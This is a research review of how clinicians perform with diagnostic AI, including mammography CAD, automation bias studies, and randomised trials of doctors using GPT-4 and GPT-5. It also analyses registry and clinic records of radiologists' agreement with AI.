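In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real mistakes by a current commercial AI. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked 14 normal ones. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

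Wrong advice seemed to help on the normal cases with false marks, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The software displayed every mark that scored at least 10, so a reader who was already worried may have found a score of 35 reassuring.

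The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All of them read without the AI first, so the study can't fully separate the AI's influence from a change in strictness. The CAD experiment 22 years earlier showed the same pattern, although its readers were different people.

### Wrong advice from language models

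A language model gives its advice as text, which can make a wrong diagnosis sound well reasoned. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

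The doctors given flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for doctors given flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the others.

The effect of each error was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the flawed recommendations did harm only in the three cases that contained errors, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But every doctor had the training and access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped or whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

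Wrong advice can also reduce the benefit doctors get from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the less experienced doctors' gains, and step-by-step reasoning from the model did not restore them.

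### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice for at least three reasons. The advice may replace the clinician's own search, so she never sees the evidence against it. It may anchor her judgment, so she sees the evidence but stays too close to the AI's answer. Or she may reasonably trust a source that is usually right.

Alberdi and colleagues considered the possibility that some readers stopped searching early when they saw no marks, and that others noticed the cancer but decided it was harmless because CAD hadn't marked it. The makers of CAD designed it to find suspicious areas, not to judge whether they were harmless.

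Trusting CAD in this way could have been reasonable. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, CAD had left 6 to 11 normal cases unmarked but only 1 or 2 cancers. A reader who had learned this was right to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues hid this change from the readers. Only 10 of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but five of those 10 thought the marks had been more useful than before.

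Even a clinician who weighs all the evidence correctly will sometimes follow a usually accurate AI when it is wrong. Following wrong advice therefore doesn't prove automation bias (giving the AI too much weight). To tell whether a clinician gave the AI too much weight, researchers need to measure more than the final answer.

| Explanation | If the AI's answer comes after the clinician's own | Where the clinician looks | If she knows the AI is often wrong |
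|---|---|---|---|
| Advice replaces search | Little effect on an answer she has already given | She may never look at the cancer | She searches more thoroughly |
| Advice anchors judgment | She still moves too far towards the AI | She looks at the cancer but dismisses it | She still moves too far |
| Reasonable trust | She moves as far as the AI's accuracy justifies | She may look less where the AI is reliable | She follows the AI less |

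Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, varied when the advice appeared. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers made 30% of the AI's categories wrong by shifting them one step. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong category in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it first, and wrongly revised their answer towards it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own first reading.

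The two rates are so close that lost search probably explains little of the effect in this experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because a radiologist who saw the AI's category first might have chosen the same wrong one anyway. The task also matters, because choosing between neighbouring categories depends mostly on judgment, whereas a reader can miss a small cancer by never looking at it.

Eye tracking can test this more directly. Taib and colleagues recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. They interpret this as reduced search effort, but a 6% fall seems small when sensitivity fell by almost half. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer. A reader who never looked at it may have stopped searching too early because of the AI, while one who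 looked straight at it and still didn't call the woman back for more tests more likely misjudged what she saw.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues found changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong. If missing marks make readers search less, they should also search less when the AI correctly leaves a normal mammogram unmarked, because they can't know whether it is right. But the set had only six of these mammograms, too few to reveal a small change.

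A narrower search isn't always harmful. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also tracked radiologists' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, yet they detected cancer more accurately, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports. A narrower search is dangerous when the cancer lies outside the flagged areas.

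When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much the advice shifts it. In Aubreville (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct independent judgments at a rate of 7%. A statistical model treated the assisted estimates as weighted averages of the experts' own estimates and the AI's. The AI's estimates had a moderate weight, which increased under time pressure.

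Aubreville interprets this as anchoring, but it could be reasonable trust. An expert should give some weight to a useful second opinion, and more if she had to form her own in a hurry. Anchoring would mean she gave the AI's advice more weight than its accuracy justified. A clearer test would vary the AI's accuracy and tell the experts how accurate it was each time. If they still moved towards advice they knew was worthless, reasonable trust couldn't be the reason.

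### Following the AI both too often and too seldom

A clinician can follow an AI's wrong advice too often and still fail to follow its correct advice often enough. These experiments therefore do not necessarily contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the clinician and the AI disagreed on 210, and the AI was right on 130 of these. Suppose the clinician can't tell when the AI is right and follows it in half of the disagreements. She accepts 40 of its 80 wrong answers, so an experiment that planted wrong advice would show serious overreliance. She also rejects 65 of its 130 right answers, so an experiment with only right advice would show serious underreliance. Overall, she would do better to follow the AI every time.

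Even a small weight on the AI can change a decision if the AI is confidently wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' fitted equation, a radiologist who puts the probability of a finding at 30% moves to about 52% if the AI gives 80%. That is well below the 91% that would be correct if the AI's evidence were independent of hers, but above 33%, the typical threshold for recommending follow-up. If the AI is wrong, she therefore recommends follow-up for a healthy patient.

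Radiologists in a real screening programme also seem to have agreed with AI too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, an AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to the trade outlet DOTmed, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those only one radiologist had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes the researchers' concern about both mistakes.

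### Error rates in experiments and in practice

One objection to these experiments is that AI systems make fewer mistakes in clinics. CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set, and 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' test set were wrong. Pesapane and colleagues say that their results show how wrong advice can influence radiologists, but not how often it does so in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls Dratsch and colleagues' study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying its figures directly to practice.

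Researchers can still use these experiments to help predict the harm by combining the results with a realistic AI error rate. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. Sensitivity over all cancers then falls by 3.2 points. The AI would outweigh this loss if it raised sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. If it missed only 2% of cancers, a gain of less than 1 point on the rest would be enough.

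This calculation assumes that a mistake misleads readers equally often whether mistakes are common or rare. Readers might check an AI more carefully once they notice that it often fails, in which case the experiments would underestimate the harm from each rare mistake. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser worries that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position, because they had learned to use CAD on cases where it missed far fewer cancers.

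An experiment with a realistic error rate would have to be much larger. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a test set with 30 cancers will include only about three that it missed. To show each reader 20 missed cancers, as Alberdi and colleagues did, researchers would need about 200 cancers, plus all the normal cases.

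## Randomised trials of doctors using language models

Image-reading software gives every doctor the same output for a given scan. With a language model such as GPT-4, the doctor usually types in a description of the patient and decides what to ask, so two doctors can get different advice about the same patient. The task is also more open-ended, because a doctor who starts from a patient's symptoms has to think of the possible diagnoses, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment judged whether particular findings were present.

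Most randomised trials of language models use vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. A vignette can have several defensible answers, so researchers often ask doctors to grade the answers with a rubric (a detailed scoring guide), without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one.

### The first trial with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that later ones usually take as their starting point. Fifty US doctors, 24 of them still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The vignettes described real patients but had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in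 training. Goh and colleagues also replaced some giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as a purple, red, lacy rash for "livedo reticularis".

For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Of the 19 points available, 15 were for the three diagnoses and these findings, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps.

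The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show augmentation. Doctors with GPT-4 also chose the right final diagnosis slightly more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Goh and colleagues then gave the same vignettes to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined. Its median score was 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4. The confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points), partly because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each. The doctors who had GPT-4 available also scored about 16 points below it, so they would probably have done much better if they had given it a good prompt and copied its answers.

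### Management decisions

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial, on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, released in 2024 and published in final form in 2025, 92 doctors worked through five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Experts wrote the cases and agreed on the rubrics.

This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review. Some of the improvement might come from the extra time. GPT-4 was also tested alone, and Bokov and colleagues note that the doctors using it did not automatically outperform it, so the trial showed augmentation but not complementarity.

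Language models helped doctors more in the management trial than in the diagnosis trial. But the two trials also differed in their cases and scoring, and according to the review, these differences could explain the contrast.

### A system designed for collaboration

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better with training in prompting, or with prompts built into the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried the second idea. They gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions on how to work with a doctor, without retraining it. The doctor and the AI were supposed to analyse the case independently. The AI then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss it with the AI before giving a final answer.

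Seventy doctors took part in the trial, which used the same six vignettes and rubric as the 2024 trial. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and could ask for the comparison table. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors wrote down their answers using conventional resources, pasted them into the system with the vignette, and then kept or revised them.

The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, both statistically significant improvements on the 75% averaged by doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither team achieved complementarity. (The 90% in the paper's abstract is the AI's median score, 89.5%, rounded.) The differences between the teams and the AI alone were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they were equally good, because the AI's score came from only 30 responses and Everett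 and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points.

The 75% baseline came from the AI-second group's own first answers, because the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's gain could therefore come from looking at the case a second time. Doctors might also put less effort into a first answer if they know AI help is coming. But the baseline was close to the 74% in the earlier trial, so they probably didn't reduce their effort much.

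The benefit was larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-second group's score for these decisions rose by 14.9 points after the doctors saw the AI's analysis, improving in 52 cases and getting worse in 12. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher still (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the new design rather than a better model, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But the doctors also differed. In the 2024 trial, 16% used ChatGPT at least weekly, while 39% of the doctors in the newer trial used generative AI that often. The doctors in the newer trial also saw a live demonstration before starting. A trial that randomised doctors to the custom system or ordinary ChatGPT would test the design better.

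### Loss of independent judgment

Showing doctors the AI's answer first could make them less likely to think of diagnoses that it missed. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened, but their trial can't show it. The AI-first doctors never recorded their own opinions before seeing the AI's, so there is nothing to compare their final answers with.

Everett and colleagues found that the AI did not analyse cases independently when the doctor answered first. They had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both at once. In a sample of 29 cases from the AI-second group, the list that the AI was meant to produce independently contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48%. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, its list contained all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same vignette in only 3%. They did not plan this analysis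 in advance and the sample was small, but the difference is large.

A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation. If the AI agrees because it has read her answer, its agreement is little evidence that she is right, and treating it as new evidence would be a form of signal dependence neglect. In principle, an easy remedy is for the software to generate the AI's analysis before receiving the doctor's.

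### A trial with GPT-5

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by preparing the AI's suggestions in advance. They used GPT-5, a newer model, on difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were French, and three-quarters were kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then change their answer. The control group had no AI or other resources.

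The doctors could list up to three diagnoses. The correct one was on the list in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. This was a large improvement, but still about 20 points below the 77.1% that GPT-5 scored alone.

The AI group scored 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, well below the control group. Its members may have tried less hard because they expected help, or the groups may have differed by chance. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of about 20 points, which is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point gain within the AI group.

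The table compares the three diagnostic trials. The first row gives median rubric scores, the next two give average rubric scores, and the last gives the share of cases with the right diagnosis on the list.

| AI and cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4, general medicine | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Custom GPT-4, AI second, same cases | 75% | 82% | 87% |
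| Custom GPT-4, AI first, same cases | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

### Meta-analyses and a trial with real patients

Reviews that pool these trials with others mostly support the claim that language models help doctors. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a small average improvement (Hedges' g = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). It compares doctors with and without a model, so it measures only augmentation.

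Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published by mid-2025 and could pool only two for most of their estimates. In two studies that scored diagnosis or management with a rubric, assisted doctors scored 4.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). But Wang and colleagues would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from −32 to +41 points, a range too wide to predict much. Some of the ten studies also tested the AI alone, and in these the team did not always beat it. Bokov and colleagues, who cite this meta-analysis and another from 2026, warn that publication bias is a substantial risk in this literature.

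Evidence from real patients is only beginning to appear. In June 2026, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported that a generative AI tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions, but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. One possible reason is that many people who visit primary care recover quickly whatever the clinician decides. This improvement in decisions is evidence of augmentation, but not by itself of complementarity.

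### Explanations for the gap

Goh and colleagues did not test why the doctors failed to benefit from GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists poor prompting, anchoring on a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible reasons, but notes that all three are still hypotheses. The later trials give some evidence about each.

**Poor prompting probably explains part of the gap in the 2024 trial.** Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used ChatGPT once at most, and none received training in how to prompt it. Those who used it more than monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored about the same either way. However, the trial had too few doctors to show that experience made the difference. Doctors came much closer to the AI's score when Everett and colleagues built the prompt into the system. But poor prompting by doctors can't explain the gap in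 the kidney trial, where they didn't have to write any prompts and still scored 20 points lower than GPT-5.

Training might help doctors in other ways. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Both groups had taken the course, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

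**The kidney trial gives direct evidence that doctors reject correct answers.** In 178 of the AI group's roughly 270 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, which is more than enough to account for the 20-point gap. They accepted a larger share of good corrections than the radiologists in the knee MRI study (48% against 16%), but still relied on the AI far too little.

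The doctors may have had reasons to be cautious. A doctor who can't tell whether a suggestion is right risks replacing a good answer with a bad one, as in the Pakistani trial where researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. In the kidney trial, only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases in which the AI was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion could be higher than 1 in 69. Still, when the AI is right twice as often as the doctor, a doctor who rejects half of its good corrections misses many correct diagnoses.

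**It is harder to tell whether anchoring causes these rejections.** If doctors stay too close to their own first diagnosis, they should do better when they see the AI's answer before forming one. Everett and colleagues' AI-first group did score higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But there are at least two other explanations for this result. The AI-second group may have received less useful advice, because their answers had influenced the AI. Or the AI-first group may have copied more from an AI that was usually better than they were. A doctor could also reject a correct suggestion without anchoring, because she doesn't know the disease or has learned to distrust chatbots.

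**The rubric may exaggerate the AI's lead in the two GPT-4 trials.** Almost 80% of the points were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence about them. A model can write a complete list in seconds, while a doctor with an hour for six cases might leave out findings she considered. Bokov and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested eight newer models on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI grader calibrated against doctors' ratings gave 81% of the models' reports full marks for their lists of possible diagnoses, but 63% of the scores for the final conclusion were 0 or 1 out of 3.

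The rubric can't be the whole explanation either. Bentegeac and colleagues counted only whether the right diagnosis was on the list, and GPT-5 still did much better than the doctors it was assisting.

### Whether the model is the best member in practice

Before GPT-4 saw a vignette, a clinician had asked about symptoms, examined the patient and chosen tests, and someone had summarised the results. The "AI alone" score therefore measures how well the model reasons about a case that people have prepared for it. Everett and colleagues add that language models often learn from text that includes similar vignettes, so the format may suit them.

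Doctors using GPT-4 had the same text as GPT-4 alone, so this doesn't explain why they did worse, but it does affect whether the model would still be the best member in a clinic. Suppose a model scores 92% when it has all the relevant information and 50% when a key finding is missing. If it questioned patients itself and missed a key finding in 10% of cases, it would average about 88%. If it missed one in 40% of cases, it would average about 75%, roughly the same as the doctors in the 2024 trial. Doctors' scores would also fall if they had to collect the information themselves, because they miss things too.

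Studies with more realistic tasks suggest that this problem also occurs in practice. Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real cases, including how well they gathered information and followed treatment guidelines. According to Bokov and colleagues, the results indicate that a model can be good at diagnosis but inadequate at the whole process. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-assisted search to find 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues report that models outperformed people in only 33% of the direct comparisons in that review, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models that are now well out of date, so the figure probably understates what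 current models can do.

Vignettes also make complementarity less likely, because they give the doctor no private information. A doctor in a clinic can notice how ill a patient looks, or remember how he was last year. In a vignette trial, the doctor and the language model get the same text, so the doctor can contribute only her general knowledge and reasoning. Amin and colleagues' model implies that a team has little to gain when its members' information overlaps this much. A doctor who does worse than GPT-5 on a written case might still contribute information it lacks when she sees the patient in person.

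This advantage could shrink. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems took medical histories themselves through conversation. In an August 2026 article in *JAMA* summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, or teams that doctors control, on five basic cognitive tasks. They expect doctors to remain involved where patients need physical procedures. The vignette trials support their argument about reasoning through a prepared case, but provide little evidence about preparing one.

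Researchers can test that work with simulated patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors interviewed a voice-based AI that played the patient, with or without help from another AI. The simulated patient did not volunteer a diagnosis and answered only what the doctor asked, so a doctor who forgot to ask about a symptom would not hear about it. Researchers could have a model question the same simulated patients without a doctor, then compare its performance with that of the doctors and the teams.

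## Records from clinics that use diagnostic software

Most experiments end within hours or days, but hospitals and screening programmes have records of how doctors use diagnostic software over years of ordinary work. These records can cover hundreds of thousands of patients, with disease at its real frequency, and can reveal slow changes in how doctors respond to the software. They also include the consequences of doctors' decisions, such as biopsies, which a test set can't.

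The main weakness of these records is that the software was usually not assigned at random. Clinics that buy it may differ from clinics that don't, and a clinic's patients may change around the time it adopts the software. A missed case also appears in the records only if someone finds it later. Suppose a clinic detects 90 of 100 cases, and only 3 of the 10 patients it missed return and are diagnosed. Its records will show 90 of 93 cases detected, a sensitivity of 97% instead of 90%.

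### The spread of CAD in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising early studies. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, explain that those studies measured how well the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. They did not show whether radiologists would make better decisions with it.

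In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study that was not part of the FDA's approval, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women whom screening had cleared but who were diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%.

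CAD marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, but also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. A clinic that recalled every woman with a mark would have recalled most of its healthy patients. The unaided radiologist was therefore the best member of the team, so with CAD, augmentation and complementarity both meant outperforming the unaided radiologist.

In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues estimate that CAD came to cost more than $400 million a year, despite little evidence that it made radiologists more accurate.

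### Results from mammography registries

Some US regions keep registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes an early registry study that Joshua Fenton and colleagues published in 2007. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, where 159 radiologists worked. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. CAD was more familiar by then, and digital mammography was replacing film.

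| | Fenton, seven facilities before CAD | Fenton, same facilities with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, false alarms clearly increased when clinics started using CAD, though CAD may not have caused the increase. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity also rose, but this could be chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer.

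The extra cancers that radiologists found with CAD may also have been less dangerous. The share of cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) rose from 28% to 37%. Some of these would never cause harm, and an undetected one may never enter the records as a missed cancer. Finding more of them can therefore raise measured sensitivity even if radiologists miss as many invasive cancers as before.

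A fall in specificity and a rise in sensitivity could just mean that radiologists had become more willing to recall women. Fenton's team therefore also compared AUCs across all 43 facilities and found 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, which suggests that CAD made radiologists worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. But most of the mammograms without CAD came from facilities that never adopted it, where patients were older and radiologists were more experienced. The team adjusted for these differences, but there may have been others it couldn't measure.

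Not every study of clinic records agreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity when single readers used CAD, with only a small increase in recalls. A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), doesn't show whether CAD helps a single reader, because it compared one reader using CAD with two readers, not with one reader without CAD.

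In Lehman and colleagues' much larger study, CAD made almost no difference to sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers detected. The results were the same when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the lack of benefit. The two groups of women differed. For example, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for this and for age, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

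The study also compared 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to their own readings without it, which removes differences in skill between radiologists who use CAD and those who don't. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without CAD and 83.3% with it, a statistically significant fall, while their specificity was about the same. They may have been missing cancers that CAD left unmarked, as readers did in laboratory studies.

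Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average cancer rate, about 230 of these would have come from women with cancer, so the 6-point difference amounts to about 15 cancers. Many of the radiologists used CAD at one site but not at another, and the sites may have had different patients. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

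### False marks when cancer is rare

Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD in practice would help radiologists find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

In the test set of 120 mammograms, CAD made 340 marks, and 18 of them, or about 1 in 19, were on a cancer. Suppose that in ordinary screening it makes 3,000 marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and marks four of the cancers once each. Then only 1 mark in 750 is on a cancer. A radiologist who learned from the test set how seriously to take a mark would take it far too seriously in a clinic.

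If she recalled a woman for 1% of the false marks, she would recall about 30 more women per 1,000. In Fenton's study, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 at the facilities that adopted CAD. If she instead learned to dismiss almost every mark, CAD would have little effect on her decisions, which is roughly what Lehman and colleagues found on average.

Neither team examined how radiologists responded to individual marks, so their results don't establish that radiologists began by recalling too many women and later learned to ignore CAD. Fenton's team found no sign that the effect of CAD changed over time, although the facilities had used it for an average of only 18 months.

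CAD predates deep learning, so its record can't show how well radiologists work with current software. Most flags would still be wrong because the disease is rare, but better software makes this problem much smaller. An AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would flag about 104 of the 1,000 women, of whom four or five would have cancer. About 1 flag in 23 would be correct, so a radiologist would have more reason to look carefully at each one.

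### Agreement with AI on blood clots in the lungs

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied newer software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung. Their data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 CT scans at eight sites of one US health system, which introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. Many of the scans predate the AI, and 53,880 have an AI result. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

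On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the number of scans on which radiologists and the AI disagreed suggests a simpler explanation.

| Per 1,000 scans | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 89 | 17 |
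| AI did not | 16 | 878 |

The radiologists rejected 17 positive results and 16 negative ones. The percentages differ mainly because the AI gave over eight times as many negative results. Even a radiologist who never looked at the AI's results would agree with most of the negative ones, because about 90% of the scans show no clot.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed about the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right or developed automation bias. The hospital or fear of being sued may also have encouraged them to agree with the AI. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

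More agreement with an AI doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 80 of which show a clot. A radiologist rejects 30 of the flags in the first year, then 12 on a similar set of scans in the second.

| | False flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Scans she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 86 |
| Second year, if she has learned which flags to trust | 12 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 92 |
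| Second year, if she has stopped checking carefully | 6 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 80 |

Her agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 88% in both versions of the second year, but her accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. If she accepted every flag, she would get 80 scans right, the same number as the AI alone.

Most of the radiologists probably had little chance to learn from their own cases. The AI flagged about 5,700 scans, and 187 radiologists worked at the sites after it arrived, so each had an average of about 31 flagged scans over up to five years. A radiologist who rejected one in six of these would have had about five rejections to learn from. The busiest radiologists saw many more flagged scans, and colleagues could have shared what they found.

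To measure accuracy, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues would have needed to know which patients really had a clot. The diagnosis in the records is the radiologist's report, which she usually wrote with the AI's result available. That report can't be used to check her accuracy, and it overstates the AI's accuracy if she tends to copy the AI's result.

Later scans give some indication of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. These included 48 patients whom only the radiologist had diagnosed with a clot. (The study gives only percentages for this group, from which the 48 is calculated.) On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the 48 had no clot. In another 31%, again only the radiologist diagnosed a clot.

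A clot can disappear within a month, especially with treatment, so these results don't show that the radiologists' first diagnoses were wrong in 54% of cases. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both detected a clot on the first scan, they both detected one on the second only 36% of the time.

There were also 26 patients for whom the radiologist had rejected the AI's positive result. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 31% of these patients had a clot and 65% did not. The radiologist may have missed a clot in some of the 31%, while others may have developed one later. Patients who return for another scan within a month are also likely to be sicker or harder to diagnose than those who don't, so these percentages may not apply to all disagreements.

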